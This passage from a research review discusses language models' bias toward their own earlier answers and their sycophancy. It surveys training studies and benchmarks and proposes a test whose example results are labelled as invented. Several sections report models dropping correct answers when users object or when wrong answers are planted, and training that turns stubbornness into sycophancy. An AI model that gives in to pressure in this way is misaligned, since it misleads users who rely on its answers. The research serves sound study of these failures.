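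Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule applied outside the model. The model estimated the risk once with its earlier estimate in view and once without it. The rule kept the estimate made with the earlier one in view only if it differed from the other in the same direction as the change in the patient's breathing measurements. A strict version kept that estimate in 5.6% of cases and, for this model, was on average no more accurate than always leaving the earlier estimate out.

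Even this experiment doesn't show whether any of the remedies would correct a biased reading of ambiguous evidence. Without special instructions, Qwen3-8B hadn't changed its estimates after neutral findings, so there was no misreading to correct. A direct test would take a model that counts an ambiguous log line as support for its diagnosis and compare the likelihood ratio it gives that line before and after the remedy.

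## Training against the bias and testing for it

Unlike prompts and edited records, training changes the model's parameters, so a model that had learned to treat its earlier answers fairly would do so even if the developer took no precautions. Researchers have trained models against several habits close to the one in the strict question, with some success. But a model can often earn the reward by learning something simpler than weighing evidence, such as accepting whatever the user said last.

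### Matching the answer to the complete problem

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* trains a model for conversations in which the facts of a problem arrive over several turns, using the model's ability to solve the problem when it gets all the facts at once. The researchers had GPT-4o split school mathematics problems into pieces for two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds a piece each turn. In the other, the user first states the whole problem with some wrong numbers and then corrects them. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model did worse than on the complete problem.

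During training, the model writes several final replies to each conversation, and the method reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward is:

reward = correctness + anchor score / number of replies

Correctness is 1 or 0. The anchor score measures how probable the reply would have been if the original model had received the complete, correct problem in one message. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so a two-token reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. A reply that relies on an outdated assumption from an earlier turn should score low, because that assumption doesn't appear in the complete problem.

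The table compares this method with the same kind of training on correctness alone. The figures are scores on mathematics problems, in percent.

| Model | Conversation | Before training | Correctness only | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | pieces | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | corrections | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pieces | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | corrections | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
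| Qwen3-4B | pieces | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | corrections | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pieces | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | corrections | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The anchor added 4 to 8 points when facts arrived in pieces but at most 2 when the user corrected earlier numbers. Ordinary training on correctness therefore produced most of the improvement in the correction conversations, where the model most clearly had to give up an old answer. The benefit also carried over to programming, which the training didn't include. Qwen3-4B's programming score rose from 37.0% to 55.2%.

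In the main experiments, the users' corrections were always right, so a model that learned to accept every correction would have scored just as well. These experiments therefore don't show whether the trained models would abandon right answers when given false corrections.

The anchor could still work for ambiguous evidence, because it compares the model's reply with the one it would have given if it had not already answered. If the model treats the timeout as uninformative when it receives the complaint and the log line together, training would push it towards the same reading after it has named the database as the cause. But if the model also misreads the log line when it receives both together, the anchor would reinforce the mistake.

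### Preferring the choice made with a short history

Wan and colleagues trained agents without needing to know which actions were right. At each step of a task, the agent proposed one action based on its full history and another based on only the most recent steps. Their method, Context Preference Learning, treats the second action as better, on the grounds that a long history encourages an agent to imitate itself. It uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the other. Training pairs both actions with the short history and adjusts only 0.4% of the model's parameters.

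After training, Qwen3-8B's average score with its full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0 across eight tasks, including mazes and online shopping. Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. Periodically clearing old steps from the record helped Qwen3-8B much more, raising its score to 68.9 without training and to 72.5 with it.

The method assumes that an agent chooses better when it knows less about what happened earlier. This may usually be true in a maze where the agent keeps repeating a failed move, but it's false when an early fact is decisive. A web shop model that learned to favour recent text might overlook the surge in traffic that the engineer mentioned at the start, and might give more weight to the engineer's latest objection. Wan and colleagues didn't measure the effect on objections, because no users in their tasks objected to right answers.

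### Planting mistakes during training

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) give that name to the way a bad context narrows a model's answers and leads it to repeat mistakes. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and 37% when the wrong answer appeared in the model's own earlier turns. On contested claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track employees, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite position was presented as their own, and in 18% when it was presented as the user's.

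The researchers then trained three small models on multiple-choice questions, rewarding right answers. Some prompts contained planted wrong answers, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier replies. For comparison, they also gave the same models ordinary training, without planted mistakes. After three planted mistakes in its own turns, Gemma-2-2B answered 55% of school science questions correctly before training, 71% after ordinary training and 88% after training with mistakes. When the user suggested a wrong answer, ordinary training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 72% to 14%, while training with mistakes raised it to 92%. Qwen3-4B already answered about 95% of the science questions correctly after planted mistakes in its own turns and did not improve on them, but it did improve on questions about what people think and feel.

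These models did learn to resist a user's wrong suggestion. However, the suggestion came with the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had already answered correctly would keep its answer after an objection. The models may also have learned to reject any answer they found in the context. On a set of very hard science questions with four options, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy after three planted mistakes rose from 3.5% to 33.8%. A model that knew nothing but ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. The main experiments didn't test whether the trained models still accepted right suggestions, which would have shown whether they had learned to reject any suggested answer.

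Training with mistakes also didn't reliably help models improve over their own repeated attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring a wrong answer only restores a model's original ability, while correcting its own failures may require an ability it lacks.

### Describing chosen and rejected options alike

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used features that favour no option, which makes their experiment closer to a test of ambiguous evidence. They use "choice-supportive bias" to mean a tendency to credit the chosen option with better qualities than it has. In each test, a model chose among five options, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and then explained the neutral ones, such as a product's modular architecture. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to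 +5 (favourable).

Before training, GPT-4o's explanations averaged +2.30 for chosen options and −3.00 for rejected ones. The researchers trained it on 2,500 generated examples. In 2,000 of them, the model had to assess the same features both in a chosen option and in a rejected one, and in the other 500 it had to answer from the listed facts. Afterwards the averages were +0.08 and −0.12. The other three models also ended near zero. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step helped less (+0.65 and −0.78), but for DeepSeek-R1 it removed the bias without any training.

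Choosing may not have caused all of the original gap. The models saw the neutral features before they chose, so a model that considered a modular architecture a slight advantage could have picked an option because it had one and then described the feature favourably. Assigning the choice at random would remove this problem, but the new random combinations of features that Zhuang and colleagues used in each trial do not.

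The researchers also asked the models which features had belonged to which option. GPT-4o-mini originally attributed 66% of the chosen option's good features correctly, compared with 34% for rejected options. After training, the figures were 47% and 53%. Training narrowed the gap, but partly by making the model less accurate about the chosen option. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether their models gave up correct choices when a user objected.

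### Learning from a teacher who is sometimes wrong

None of these methods teaches a model how much to update on a piece of evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Communications*. In each of their task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant must infer the user's preferences. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly reaches 81% accuracy, while ordinary models often stopped improving after one round.

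Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate one of two teachers. One, called the oracle, always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in early rounds because it had little information about the user. Models learned more from the Bayesian program. On a hotel task that they hadn't trained on, Gemma's accuracy was 37% originally, 53% after learning from the oracle and 66% after learning from the Bayesian program. When choosing real products for online shoppers, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. A plausible reason is that the oracle gives the right answer before any evidence supports it, which teaches a model to guess confidently, while the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, are based on the evidence so far.

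The trained models also learned that some choices reveal more about a user's preferences than others. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice shows a lot about how they feel about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every respect may show less. Gemma's recommendations reflected this difference only after training, most strongly with the Bayesian teacher. A model needs the same skill to ignore an ambiguous timeout, although Qiu and colleagues didn't test evidence that favours neither side.

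Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined how these Gemma models reach their recommendations. The model trained on the Bayesian program matched that program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the oracle. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model. The researchers then altered the internal activity that represents the user's preferences and measured how well the recommendations changed to fit the new preferences. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model scored 0.52, where about 0.5 is chance. Bayesian training therefore seems to help a model act on what it has inferred, which could matter for models that judge evidence correctly but don't use that judgement.

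In the flight task, the simulated user's choice is nearly always honest evidence, so the model is right to follow it closely. No user insists on a wrong answer, so the main experiments in the two papers don't show whether Bayesian training makes models easier or harder to talk out of a right answer.

### Why rewarding changes of mind is risky

If a developer trains a model only on conversations in which its first answer is wrong and the next message gives a good reason to change it, the model can earn the full reward by changing its answer every time. Even if changing is right in only 90% of conversations, always changing earns 90% of the reward, while a model that judges each message with 85% accuracy earns 85%. Training would then favour always changing over judgement, and replace stubbornness with sycophancy. If changing is right half the time, always changing and never changing both earn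 only 50%.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found this effect in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on debates in which it should accept persuasion, on debates in which it should resist, or on a balanced mixture. Before training, arguments for false claims misled it in 61% of cases. This rose to 86% after training only to accept, and fell to 15% after training only to resist and 23% after balanced training. The challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" lowered the original model's accuracy from 73% to 40%, but accuracy stayed at 73% after balanced training. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%.

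Training on a balanced mixture doesn't always work. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four smaller models to keep right answers when a user merely objected, to correct wrong answers when given a reference note, or to do both. On a fact-checking task, training Llama-3.1-8B only to keep right answers reduced how often it abandoned them by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong answers from the note by 54 points. On mathematics questions, training it only to correct wrong answers increased corrections by 15 points, but also increased how often it abandoned right answers by 12 points. In 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set, training on both goals did not improve both behaviours together. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain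 why it is hard to change one alone.

Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single reward score confuses giving in to pressure with ignoring evidence, and they use separate reward terms for resisting pressure and following evidence. Developers also have reason to check for sycophancy after any such training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested models at successive training stages and found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after the first stage, text prediction, but present in every version with further training.

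Even a balanced set of good and bad reasons to change an answer teaches a model little about ambiguous evidence. If training rewards only the final answer, a rise in confidence from 75% to 82% after the timeout doesn't affect the reward, because the answer is the database either way. Rewarding accurate probabilities would penalize the rise, but only slightly. If the right confidence is 75%, reporting 82% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.82 − 0.75)², or about 0.005. Training a model to report the right likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, an approach similar to Qiu and colleagues' use of a teacher, would give a much clearer signal.

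### A complete test of the strict claim

For a full test, the experimenters first collect cases with two possible answers and write new items of evidence that seem to favour neither. Experts rate how strongly each item favours one answer over the other. The model rates the items too, in conversations that contain no earlier answer. The experimenters keep items whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, for instance between 0.8 and 1.25. The model then rates these items again, because some will have passed by luck and the first ratings would make them look more neutral than they are.

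Each item then appears in five versions of the conversation record. One has no earlier answer, two have opposite planted answers labelled as the model's own, and two have those same two answers labelled as another model's. Everything else stays the same, including all background facts that could affect how to read the item. The new item appears without comment, as output from a monitoring tool.

The experimenters ask which answer the item favours and by how much, and, in a separate copy of the same version, how probable each answer now is. They also ask for the probabilities after the planted answer appears but before the item does, since seeing the answer can raise confidence by itself. Swapping the order of the two answers in the questions guards against a preference for whichever comes first. If a conversation contains several items, their order should vary too.

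The table gives invented results for the timeout. A ratio above 1 means the model reads the line as favouring the database, and a ratio below 1 means it reads the line as favouring the network link.

| Earlier answer in the record | Likelihood ratio the model gives the timeout |
|---|---|
| none | 1.2 |
| database, labelled as the model's own | 1.8 |
| network link, labelled as the model's own | 0.8 |
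| database, labelled as another model's | 1.44 |
| network link, labelled as another model's | 1.0 |

The effect of the earlier answer on the reading is:

*b* = √(ratio after "database" / ratio after "link")

For the model's own answers, *b* = √(1.8 / 0.8) = 1.5. The earlier answer makes the timeout look 1.5 times as favourable to that answer as it would with no earlier answer, whichever cause the record names. A fair reader's *b* is 1, even if the line slightly favours one side, because this affects both ratios equally. For another model's answers, *b* = √(1.44 / 1.0) = 1.2, so the ownership effect is 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25. If only the text mattered, the two values of *b* would be equal. With many items, the experimenters should average the logarithms of *b*, so that a bias of 1.5 in one item and 1/1.5 in another cancel out.

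The model's probabilities can be used to check its rating of the evidence. Suppose the model is 75% sure of the database before it sees any earlier answer, 80% sure once the record shows "database", and 88% sure after the timeout. Its odds rise from 3:1 to 4:1, then to about 7.2:1. Only the last increase, a factor of 1.8, comes from the timeout, and it matches the model's own rating. If the model had instead rated the line as neutral while its odds still rose by a factor of 1.8, it would have rated the evidence correctly but updated as if the line favored the database.

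The test also needs items that clearly favour one side, say by 4 to 1, in each direction. Without them, a model that called every item neutral would have a *b* of 1 and look unbiased. Clear items also show whether the earlier answer distorts the model's reading of all evidence or mainly of ambiguous evidence.

The model may never have given a planted answer itself. When it is nearly undecided, experimenters can avoid this problem by sampling its first reply many times. The model will sometimes name the database and sometimes the link, and the experimenters can use these replies, with any reasoning removed, instead of planted ones.

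The same test can evaluate a training method. Successful training would bring *b* close to 1 and leave the model's ratings of the clear items at about 4 to 1. To check that training hasn't replaced the bias with sycophancy, the experimenters should add conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason, and confirm that the model doesn't abandon the answer more often than it did before training.

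### What existing benchmarks leave out

*AGM-Bench* bases its standard of rationality on Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of belief revision. The theory treats beliefs as statements that a reasoner either accepts or doesn't, and sets rules for changing them. For example, a reasoner should accept new information, avoid contradictions and change its beliefs no more than necessary. The benchmark applies six such rules, and others for repeated revisions, to 2,400 artificial reasoning problems.

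The seven models tested usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more than they should have. Over several revisions, they kept information that the conversation had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. A model can make both errors in the same conversation. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than standard chat models but got worse faster over repeated ones.

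The theory could be used to catch a model that treated the timeout as proof of a database fault, because the log line doesn't imply that conclusion. But the theory doesn't represent degrees of belief, so it can't be used to assess a rise from 75% to 82%. The benchmark's summary also doesn't mention comparing opposite earlier answers or answers with different authors.

Two other benchmarks also test whether models revise conclusions when the premises change. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds or withdraws information over several turns of a logic problem. The dataset in *Belief Revision* adds premises that may undermine an earlier conclusion, and about 30 models generally struggled with it. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) also allows for information that should leave a belief unchanged, as ambiguous evidence should. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026)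 comes closer to measuring degrees of belief, because it tracks models' beliefs as evidence accumulates.

CoPE-Bench, from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), separates evidence from social pressure best of these. It asks a model each question in six conditions: alone, with a user's correct claim, with a user's wrong claim, with information that agrees with the model's neutral answer, with information that conflicts with that answer, and with both a wrong claim and conflicting information. To adapt it to the strict question, researchers would have to add information that fits both answers and show it after opposite earlier answers.
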